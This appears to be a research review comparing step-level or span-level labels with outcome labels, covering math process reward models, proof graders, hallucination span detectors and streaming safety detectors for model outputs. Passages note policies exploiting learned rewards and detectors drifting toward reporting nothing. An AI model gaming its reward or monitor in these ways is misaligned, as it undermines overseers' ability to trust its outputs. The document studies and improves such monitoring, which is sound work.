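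Step rewards can remove this obstacle. A model can solve the problem by going through the hidden positions one at a time and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that, with a reward for each of these steps, a simplified transformer learns all of them in a single update. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, a transformer can also learn to reason in several steps from outcome rewards alone, but only with suitable training data.

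Jia and colleagues suggest that if step labels do better in experiments, the likely cause is the limits of current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. A developer who has to use those algorithms may still need step labels. But where coverage is good, a better algorithm could get better results from the same outcome labels, without more step labels.

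## Step labels against outcome labels in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have mostly used mathematics problems to test whether today's algorithms need step labels. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and solutions already come in steps that a person can judge.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2022, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems that a model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step. People estimated reasoning error by checking 200 such solutions from each model.

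Each system below sampled 96 solutions per problem, then chose one by majority vote (taking the most common answer) or with the help of a reward model.

| What the policy learned from | How it chose | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
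| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two policies got about the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on human-written solutions made far fewer reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues count training on such solutions as process supervision. However, nobody labelled the steps in that policy's own solutions, so the difference shows the value of imitating good examples.

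The ORM and the PRM chose among solutions from the same policy, so they offer a closer comparison of labels. The advantage of step labels was small and uncertain. The PRM got about nine more test problems right, and about two fewer of its 200 checked solutions had reasoning errors. Two people checked each solution, and they often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both saw gives a reasoning error rate of 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM, while counting every error that either saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%. The PRM also started as a copy of the ORM, so it had already learned from outcome labels.

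Checking only the final answer misses some bad reasoning. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the model had to find how many he uses in two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct 12. A policy rewarded directly for right answers had a reasoning error of 12.4%, even with an ORM choosing among its solutions. Training on solutions selected by the ORM's score instead reduced reasoning error to 5.5%, although the ORM had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps is easier for an ORM than working out the answer itself.

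### Labels up to the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The annotators knew the right final answer but had no reference solution that might have biased them towards one method.

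"Let's Verify Step by Step" labels each solution only up to the first wrong step, partly to keep the comparison between step labels and outcome labels fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, because every step is right. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 6, the outcome label records only that the solution is wrong, while the step labels also record that steps 1 to 5 are right and that step 6 contains the first mistake. Labeling steps 7 to 10 as well would have given the process reward model (PRM) a further advantage beyond the location of that mistake.

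The rule also keeps the human effort similar for step and outcome labels. Without an answer key, a person can reject a solution only by finding a mistake in it, so marking the mistake's location takes little extra work. MATH has an answer key, so outcome labels take much less work there, but Lightman and colleagues expected such keys to be rare for more complex tasks.

In the large-scale experiment, both reward models were versions of GPT-4. With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM rates highly.

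The labels may not explain this whole gap, because the training sets also differed. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM. The PRM was trained on harder solutions, mostly wrong ones that an earlier PRM had rated highly, and only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues tried adding these solutions to the ORM's training data, but the ORM didn't improve.

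### Changing only the label

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with much smaller models. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and used the large PRM in place of human annotators. They labeled each set of solutions in three ways. The example below shows how each kind of label treats a solution whose fourth step is wrong, assuming that the large PRM notices the mistake.

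| Source of the label | If the final answer is right | If the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | correct | wrong |
| Large PRM, one verdict on the solution | wrong | wrong |
| Large PRM, step labels | steps 1 to 3 correct, step 4 wrong | steps 1 to 3 correct, step 4 wrong |

The table contains two outcome baselines because final-answer checks have two weaknesses. They don't locate mistakes, and they pass solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Using the large PRM's judgment as the outcome label fixes only the second weakness, so comparing that baseline with the step labels measures how much locating mistakes helps.

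Step labels did best at every training-set size when the small reward models picked the best of 500 solutions. Training on the large PRM's verdicts worked noticeably better than training on final-answer checks, so both weaknesses matter. Lightman and colleagues consider the verdicts the more relevant baseline because they think bad reasoning leads to a right answer more often in MATH than in other fields.

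This is good evidence that training on the location of the first mistake helps a reward model choose solutions. It is less clear how well the result applies to human labels, because a model made all the step labels, and its judgments may be easier for another model to learn than those of several people. Lightman and colleagues also didn't train a policy against any of these reward models.

### Choosing what to label

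The researchers used the same setup to test active learning, in which the most informative examples are chosen for labelling. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from this model. Each of these solutions contains a mistake that the small PRM penalised too little, so labelling it is likely to teach the next model something new.

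The slopes of the learning curves suggest that this method is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The method needs the answer key to find wrong solutions, so the gain comes from using outcome labels and step labels together. Retraining the small PRM along the way made the process unstable and brought no further improvement.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question.

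| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM got about 21 more questions right than the ORM. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams (American tests taken for university credit), and its overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC competitions. These two models had different training sets, so the results confirm that the PRM was better on new questions, but not that its labels were the only reason.

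Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between step and outcome labels. In the small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels were clearly better only when there were more of them.

### When better error-finders choose worse

Few developers could afford hundreds of thousands of human step labels, so many used rollouts to label steps instead, as in Math-Shepherd. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance this sacrificed. They trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. They then tested each version on choosing the best of eight solutions on seven test sets and on finding the first mistake in the solutions of ProcessBench.

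| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Apart from the one trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the models rank in opposite orders on finding errors and choosing solutions. The model trained on human labels found errors best, despite having the smallest dataset, but chose solutions slightly worse than the models trained on the new data. The four models differ only slightly in choosing solutions, where a majority vote beat them all with 66.2%, but they differ widely in finding errors. Rollouts and the language model labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between the models trained on their labels can't come from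 differences in the solutions labelled.

Right answers with wrong reasoning help explain the reversal. Suppose only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and it does so through two mistakes that cancel. A PRM that detects a mistake gives this solution a low score and may choose another, which counts as a failure on the test, while a PRM that misses both mistakes passes. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems.

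ProcessBench includes 521 solutions of this kind. Summing the results across problem sets gives 19 solutions in which the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the faulty step, and 174 for the PRM trained on human labels. The gap is so large partly because rollout-based labeling counts a mistaken step as correct if the model can still recover from it.

Several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of candidate solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were behaving much like ORMs. For PRMs trained on rollouts, scoring a solution by its last step alone worked better than multiplying the step scores or taking the minimum. This makes sense if each score is a forecast of success, because the last forecast is based on the whole solution. For PRMs trained on human or model judgments, the product and the minimum worked better.

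Value labels also become more useful for finding errors as a solution nears its end. In their paper on bi-directional rewards, Chen and colleagues compared a PRM trained on correctness labels with one trained on value labels. The correctness model detected errors better in early steps, and the value model did better in later ones. A mistake is less likely to be repaired when few steps remain, so correctness and value agree more closely there.

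### Repairing rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if its rollout labels and a language model's judgments put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

They also tested how many of the eight rollouts should succeed before a step counts as correct. Every threshold above one success made the PRM worse at both tasks. A likely reason is that strict thresholds reject too many steps that are correct but leave a hard problem still to solve. If the model succeeds from such a step 30% of the time, a threshold of five successes would reject the step 94% of the time.

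Before filtering, labeling steps with the share of successful rollouts worked about as well as pass-or-fail labels, but after filtering, pass-or-fail labels did substantially better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully correct step often gets a share below 1, which makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect one.

### How much choosing solutions depends on step labels

To choose among solutions, a reward model only needs to score a correct one highest. It can do this even if it misjudges many steps or rates every solution too low. To locate an error, however, it has to judge each step against a fixed threshold.

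Two 72-billion-parameter reward models from the Qwen team, which includes Zhang and colleagues, were almost equally good at choosing correct solutions but differed widely at finding errors. The outcome reward model (ORM) chose a correct solution for 68.9% of problems and the process reward model (PRM) for 69.3%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. The ORM wrongly flagged an error in 42% to 54% of the correct solutions, depending on the problem set. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

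Choosing among eight solutions leaves a reward model little room to show an advantage, because a majority vote gets 66.2% of these problems right and a perfect chooser would get 74.7%. With more solutions, a reward model has more convincing wrong ones to reject, which may partly explain why Lightman and colleagues saw a larger gap.

Chen and colleagues used up to 512 solutions per problem and had a language model label the steps. Their PRM beat their ORM by an average of 1.0 to 1.6 points, depending on which of three language models they started from. Increasing the number of solutions from 128 to 512 raised the PRM's lead from 1.2 to 2.2 points for one of these models and barely changed it for the other two. So a larger pool doesn't always favour step labels, and label quality probably matters too.

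### Training a policy

In reinforcement learning, a reward model has to stay accurate as the policy's solutions change, and it has to use little enough compute to score millions of them. Uesato and colleagues trained one policy against an outcome reward model (ORM) and another against a process reward model (PRM), and the results were nearly the same. Final-answer error was 12.7% with the ORM versus 12.9% with the PRM, and reasoning error was 3.4% versus 3.8%.

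In 2025, DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero, a large model and forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, by rewarding only correct final answers and use of the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run included 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions.

The company had also tried process reward models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it gives three reasons for abandoning them:

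- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough solutions.
- A policy learns to exploit a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the process.

The third reason also applies to learned ORMs, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward model for reasoning tasks. It was therefore partly choosing a program over a learned model, regardless of the size of the labelled unit. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and it cautions that its failure with them doesn't prove they can't work. Its account gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

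Labels that stop at the first mistake also work poorly for long solutions of this kind. R1-Zero sometimes stops partway through a solution, rechecks its work and tries again. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after a major mistake as incorrect, including the step that fixes it. A policy trained on such labels could learn to avoid mistakes but would get no credit for correcting them.

A newer experiment favours step rewards, though it used a far smaller model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO. For the step reward, a program compares the calculations in a solution with those in a reference solution, and the reward is the share that match. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured accuracy on the full test set and the validity of the reasoning on 45 problems.

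| Reward in training | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

Palandye and colleagues found that step rewards raised accuracy by ten points over outcome rewards. They also write in their abstract that step rewards made the reasoning more valid, but their measurements show that it was less valid when step rewards were used alone. The model trained this way sometimes repeated steps or strayed from the problem before returning to the right calculation. Adding a little outcome reward seems to have fixed this while slightly lowering accuracy. But a mix with only 10% step reward got 49.3% of answers right, less than outcome reward alone. The researchers suspect that the two rewards conflict, though chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

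The experiment doesn't test where rewards are placed, because the program averages the step scores into one number for the whole solution. The gain probably comes from the partial credit and the extra information in the reference solutions. GRPO sampled five solutions per problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five attempts fail 59% of the time, and the outcome reward gives no training signal. The step reward can still score the attempt that got furthest higher than the others.

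Step labels would help weak models most. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on AIME problems with outcome rewards, although a later run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did. A strong policy solves enough problems for answer checks to be informative, and nobody has to write reference solutions. *VeriGate* adds step scores to GRPO and aims to keep the reliability of checking answers with a program.

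### Proofs

Outcome labels are not easy to obtain for proofs, because the statement to be proved is known from the start and a faulty proof can end with the same line as a valid one. Someone has to judge the argument itself, and marking the first mistake then takes little extra effort, as in any task without an answer key.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. Experts mark the first fatal error, which is the earliest step at which the proof as a whole becomes invalid, and any recoverable errors, which are local faults that don't necessarily invalidate the proof. Only a proof with neither counts as fully correct. The experts also explain the mistakes in a comment, so researchers can test whether an automatic grader found the real problem or only reached the right verdict by chance.

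The location of a mistake can be harder to define in a proof than in a short calculation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests graders on mathematics papers by comparing the errors they flag with the places that the papers' authors later corrected. If the correction is to Theorem 2.1 and the grader flags one equation in its proof, a lenient rule counts this as a match. A strict rule requires the correction and the flagged error to be at the same level of the proof. The paper's method beat its baseline under both rules, by a wider margin under the strict one.

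Other graders judge the whole proof. The 32-billion-parameter version of *ProofVerifier* (2026) reached 82.4% accuracy on human-labelled proofs. Graders can also give partial credit. One prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has a model score proofs from 0 to 7, using a reference solution and a marking scheme with checkpoints and deductions. The scheme is only advisory, so a proof that takes another valid route can still get full marks.

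A reference solution and marking scheme make a considerable difference to grading. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that, without them, a grader based on OpenAI's o3 scored proofs too high in more than 60% of cases. Even with better information, the paper's own grader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that had false central claims but followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques. A label on the false claim would identify the error such a grader missed, which a low score for the whole proof would not do.

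None of these results compares a grader trained on step labels with one trained on verdicts about whole proofs. With TIPS, Fan and colleagues showed that verdicts can be enough when a model writes out its checks, but they took their verdicts from problems with known answers. For a new proof, an expert would have to supply the verdict.

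## What span labels add to detectors

Several teams have trained the same detector of false or harmful text with and without span labels, which gives a more direct comparison than the work on proof graders does. Span labels mark where the faults are, so they should help a detector locate them. It's less clear that they help it decide whether a response contains a fault at all, because training on response-level labels alone already rewards checking every claim.

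### One detector, two rewards

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained a reward model on RAGTruth and its human span labels. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It reads the source and the response, gives a verdict on whether the response contains a hallucination, and lists the hallucinated passages. It learns through GRPO, and each attempt earns

- 0 if its format is invalid
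- 1 if the format is valid but the verdict is wrong
- 1 + F if both are right.

F is the span F1, which measures the character overlap between the listed passages and the marked ones. If the verdict is right but no listed passage overlaps a marked one, F is 0, and the attempt gets no more reward than one with the wrong verdict. The researchers also trained a second version that was rewarded only for its verdicts, and a third by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce labelled examples instead of rewarding its own attempts.

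| Version of Qwen3-4B | F1 for verdicts on whole responses | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.58 | 37.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.37 | 44.58 |
| Reward for verdicts only | 77.40 | 44.43 |
| Reward for verdicts and spans | 78.08 | 50.38 |

Adding the span reward raised the verdict score by 0.68 points and the score for locating hallucinations by 5.95. The verdict gain is too small to rely on. Yu, Jiang and colleagues give one score per detector, without error margins, and say they ran each of their later experiments only once. Adding training data about writing quality, which has little to do with hallucinations, changed the verdict score by 0.33 points.

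The percentages fit a test set with about 943 hallucinated responses. The version with the span reward caught 675 of them and the version without it caught 685, but the span reward reduced false alarms from 143 to 111. The span reward therefore made the detector somewhat less likely to flag a response, which helped on balance.

The gain in locating errors is more convincing because it appears in all three parts of the test: 3.6 points for summaries, 4.9 for answers to questions and 8.0 for descriptions of businesses, which neither version had seen in training. Some of the gain may come from learning how much text RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark, rather than from noticing more errors.

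Rewarding verdicts alone had already raised span F1 by 7.1 points, slightly more than the span reward then added. Fan and colleagues saw a similar by-product when they rewarded only verdicts on mathematical solutions. The 7.1-point gain was almost entirely in summaries and answers, and span F1 rose by only 1.2 points on the unfamiliar business descriptions.

Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on answers to questions, with 70.48 for verdicts and 61.26 for spans, compared with 67.75 and 53.63 for the version with both rewards. Its overall score is poor because it did badly on business descriptions, which account for about three fifths of the hallucinated responses in the test. It caught only 52% of the hallucinated descriptions, and its verdict score on all business descriptions was 65.09, compared with 85.41 for the untrained model. The training method can therefore matter as much as the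 choice of labels.

### When reporting nothing pays best

A span reward can make a detector too cautious. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a method called RL4HS. The detector writes out its reasoning and then lists the hallucinated spans. Its reward is the span F1, or 1 if the response has no hallucinations and the list is empty.

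Hallucinated responses are harder for the detector than clean ones. It gets full marks on a clean response by listing no spans, but on a hallucinated one it has to find the right words, and small mistakes lower the score sharply. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each of two responses, listing no spans in four attempts and some spans in the other four.

| Response | Rewards for listing nothing | Rewards for listing spans | Average advantage for listing nothing |
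|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.00 |
| Hallucinated | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | −0.47 |

Listing nothing has an average advantage of +0.26 across both responses, although it was right only half the time. Training therefore pushes the detector towards listing nothing. Su and colleagues saw precision stay high while recall fell.

The researchers multiply the advantages for clean responses by 0.5. In the example, this lowers the average advantage of listing nothing to +0.01. Lowering the reward for clean responses from 1 to 0.5 wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would also halve.

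They tested this correction on RAGTruth with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Span reward with GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| Span reward with the correction | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |

With 14 billion parameters, the corrected method scored 58.3 and supervised fine-tuning scored 55.4. The researchers also tried removing the division by the standard deviation and scaling the reward directly, but the best of three settings scored only 54.7.

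All of these models learned from span labels, so the results show how to use such labels but not how much they improve verdicts. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned model doesn't reason before it answers.

The reward in *HARPO* probably has the same imbalance. If an empty list of spans on a clean response counts as a perfect match, a correct "clean" verdict always gets a reward of 2, while a correct "hallucinated" verdict gets 2 only if the spans match exactly. This could explain why the detector with the span reward flagged fewer responses.

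### Errors made to order

Location labels take almost no effort to produce when software inserts the errors. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a reward model for image descriptions. A language model makes one or two small changes to a correct description, such as replacing "dog" with "cat". A program then compares the two versions and labels the changed tokens as wrong.

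The researchers trained a token-level model and a response-level one on the same descriptions, with the same network and settings. The only difference was whether the loss covered every token or just the last one. To get a verdict from the token-level model, they pass a description only if every token passes. With PaliGemma-3B as the base model, verdicts were right this often:

| Type of error | Loss on the last token | Loss on every token |
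|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Text in the image | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Number of objects | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| Counterfactual statement | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Wrong attribute | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Small objects | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Spatial relations | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| All | 81.1% | 83.1% |

Token labels improved overall performance by 2.0 points with PaliGemma and by 1.5 with the larger Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. PaliGemma's gain depends heavily on one error type, wrong objects. Across the other seven types, its simple average is 0.8 points lower with token labels.

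Fu and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing rule hurts performance on small objects and spatial relations, because one flagged token is enough to fail the whole description. If each token in a correct description has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, 9.5% of correct 100-token descriptions fail. But false alarms like these should lower accuracy on every type of error, so the rule is probably not the whole explanation. The fact that spatial errors involve a relation between objects isn't enough to explain the result either, because swapped attributes also involve one, and the token-level model did slightly better on those.

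Finding the wrong tokens was still hard. The token-level model's accuracy was 98.6%, but labelling every token as correct would also score above 95%, because few tokens are wrong. Average precision for the wrong tokens, which would be 100% if every wrong token ranked above every correct one, was only 41.3%.

Error locations were useful for correction even when they were imperfect. Three vision-language models revised a total of 60 descriptions that the token-level model had flagged. When the prompt included the suspicious words, 27 descriptions improved and 5 got worse, compared with 8 and 5 when the prompt included only an instruction to fix the errors. People who corrected descriptions from an existing dataset took 33 seconds per description with highlighted words and 111 seconds without them.

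### Text that isn't finished

A verdict on a complete response comes too late if the user is reading the text as the model writes it. Detectors trained on complete responses perform worse when they are run repeatedly on the unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* measured this drop and compared these detectors with others trained on both token and response labels. The scores are averages of the F1 for harmful and harmless responses.

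| Base model | Response labels, tested on complete text | The same detector, tested on growing text | Token and response labels, tested on growing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

Most of the loss came from false alarms. The largest detector wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses when it checked them only once complete, and 37% when it checked them token by token. A detector that checks at every token has many more chances to make a mistake.

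Adding token labels brought the two smaller detectors back to about the level they had reached on complete text, but not above it. The 7-billion-parameter detector exceeded that level, but mainly because its response-level counterpart had performed unusually badly, worse than a model about a fifth its size.

These results don't show whether the detectors needed labels marking where the harm was or only needed training on unfinished text. The token labels were also crude. A language model picked out the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful.

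### Practice or location

Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, come closer to separating the two. Their detector, ToRA, shares most of its computation with the language model that is writing the response, and scores each token as it appears. A version trained only on labels at the final token can judge complete responses, but nothing in its training tells it what score to give an unfinished one. The researchers therefore add labels at intermediate positions:

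1. They pick 128 random positions in each training response.
2. If the response is safe, every position gets the label 0.
3. If it is unsafe, an existing streaming detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, looks for the point where the unsafe content begins. Positions before that point get 0, and later ones get 1.
4. If Qwen3Guard-Stream finds no such point, as happened in 11.6% of unsafe responses, the intermediate positions get 0 and only the final token keeps its unsafe label.

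Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged at most 5% of safe validation responses at any point, which made the comparison fair. The detector caught 19.9% of unsafe responses with final-token labels alone and 83.5% with the intermediate labels. The F1 for verdicts on complete responses was near 81.5 in both cases, so testing only on finished text would have missed the difference.

A smaller experiment suggests that most of this gain doesn't depend on knowing where the harm begins. A version of ToRA without the starting points from Qwen3Guard-Stream still caught 85.0% of unsafe responses. Presumably the intermediate positions of an unsafe response all took the label of the whole response, though Zibakhsh and colleagues don't say so explicitly. This version was mainly slower, typically raising the alarm 25 tokens after the unsafe content began, compared with 5 for the version with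 the starting points. With the extra 20 tokens, the user would see about one more sentence of harmful text.

The smaller experiment used one training run, while the main results average three. All the accuracy tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, so larger detectors might need less help with unfinished text. The starting points came from a model, and the Qwen team had derived that model's token labels from response labels, so nobody had to mark spans by hand to train ToRA.

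### The case for sentences

A single token often means little by itself, so it is an awkward unit for a safety decision. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* for checking text one sentence at a time. Their system holds back each new piece of text until the detector approves it. The language model writes the next piece during each check, so the user rarely has to wait. An average response of 160 tokens needs 16 checks instead of 160. The pieces average only 10 tokens because the program also splits at commas, so many are clauses rather than sentences.

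The training annotations mark the first piece of each unsafe response that contains unsafe evidence. The researchers cut each of these responses off at several points, labeling versions that end before the evidence "safe" and those that include it "unsafe". They compared a detector trained only on complete responses with one also trained on the truncated versions.

| Test set and training data | Caught within two pieces | Average piece at first alarm |
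|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, complete responses | 61.3% | 8.87 |
| WildGuardTest, complete and partial | 88.7% | 2.58 |
| StreamSafe, complete responses | 66.9% | 2.15 |
| StreamSafe, complete and partial | 89.8% | 1.68 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the location labels. The first detector had about 7,000 training examples and the second had 56,000. Yu, Wang and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for the first detector, and a detector that flags text more readily will catch harm earlier. A lower threshold would also raise detection later in the response, so the gain there doesn't rule out a change of threshold as the only cause, although they argue that it does.

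The measure also favours early alarms because it counts pieces from the start of the response, not from the start of the harm. If the first harmful words are in the fifth piece, an alarm at the second still counts as a success. ToRA's delay of 5 tokens is more informative because it is counted from where the harm begins.

The finished detector's speed doesn't seem to come from flagging too many safe responses. On WildGuardTest, it flagged 4.5% of safe responses at some point, close to the 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which caught only 52.8% of unsafe responses within two pieces. However, the two systems had different training data, and Qwen3Guard-Stream checks tokens with a different kind of network. Nobody has trained the same detector on token labels and on sentence labels for the same responses, so the evidence that training on partial text helps is stronger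 than the evidence that the sentence is the best unit to label.

The computation saved by checking less often depends on the detector. The savings are large when each check requires a separate language model. ToRA, however, shares weights and stored calculations with the language model it checks, so checking every token adds only about 3.5% to the time needed to generate it.

### What a fair test would hold constant

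When the training texts were the same, local labels changed results on whole-response verdicts by at most two points. They helped more with locating errors, and the largest gains came from training detectors on unfinished text. To measure how much location information contributes to those gains, both detectors should train on the same partial responses, one with labels that change where the error begins and the other with the whole response's label at every position. Each detector also needs several training runs, because the differences in verdicts are small.

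The two detectors should also have the same false-alarm rate, and the rule that turns token scores into a verdict on the response needs as much tuning as the response-level detector. Otherwise a bad rule can look like a weakness of token labels, as may have happened with spatial relations in *TLDR*.

Artificial errors need special care because a detector can learn to recognize them by their wording or length. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of answers that models write after consulting tools such as search engines or databases. One kind of error was an offer to do something for which no tool existed. At first, 99% of these examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like", so a detector could recognize them without checking which tools were available. A detector could also use length to recognize two other kinds of error, because unsupported additions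 made answers longer and omissions made them shorter.

The researchers rewrote the offers and put similar wording into correct answers. To remove the length clue, they paired identical answers with different tool results, so that the answer was faulty in one case and correct in the other. A detector has to read the tool results to tell the two apart. If clues like these remain in the training and test data, detectors trained with either kind of label can score high, and comparing their scores shows little about which kind is better for detecting real errors.

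The advantage of span labels also depends on which faults a dataset includes. Every hallucinated response in RAGTruth has a marked span, but span labels would lose their advantage on omissions, which leave no text to mark. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov and colleagues include answers that leave out information the user asked for, and these have only a response-level label, which still proved reliable. In a check of 500 examples, 97% of the labels for this category were confirmed, the same share as for correct answers and a higher share than for any other kind of error.

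None of these experiments gives both detectors the same annotation budget. Yu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that span labels take much more work than verdicts, but they trained both versions on the same responses. With an equal budget, the version without span labels could have learned from more responses. The extra examples could easily make up the 0.68-point difference in verdicts, but it's less clear that they would close the six-point gap in locating errors.

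## Generalization to new lengths, domains and models

Most of the tests so far used text much like the training data. In practice, a detector soon has to process longer answers, unfamiliar subjects and the output of models that didn't exist when annotators made the labels. Training on span labels could improve or worsen its performance on such text.

Suppose a language model often makes mistakes about law but rarely about geography. A detector trained only on labels for whole answers can do well by flagging every answer about law, but this shortcut fails when the detector is used on a model that is accurate about law. Span labels make the shortcut less useful. An answer about a court case contains both right and wrong tokens, all on the same topic, so the detector has to use something other than topic to tell them apart. By this argument, a detector trained on span labels learns to detect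 the errors themselves and should transfer well.

But span labels can also create shortcuts. If annotators mark "poison" in many harmful answers, a detector can learn to react to the word and flag a harmless page about poisonous mushrooms. Fang and colleagues argue that detectors trained on token labels overfit in this way. Span labels can have both effects at once, because they weaken cues that are constant across an answer and strengthen cues that are common in the marked words.

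### Trained on entities, tested elsewhere

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on their entity labels. The linear probe takes a token's activations h from a layer 95% of the way through the language model and computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

For one kind of detector, training adjusts only the weights w and bias b. The other kind also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights in the model's earlier layers, to make the activations easier to classify. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers add a penalty to limit this.

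They compared the probes with semantic entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how widely the answers spread over the groups. The scores below are AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. On the first three tests, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5.

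| Test set | Similar text in training? | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | yes | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | yes | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | no | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| MATH (competition problems) | no | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

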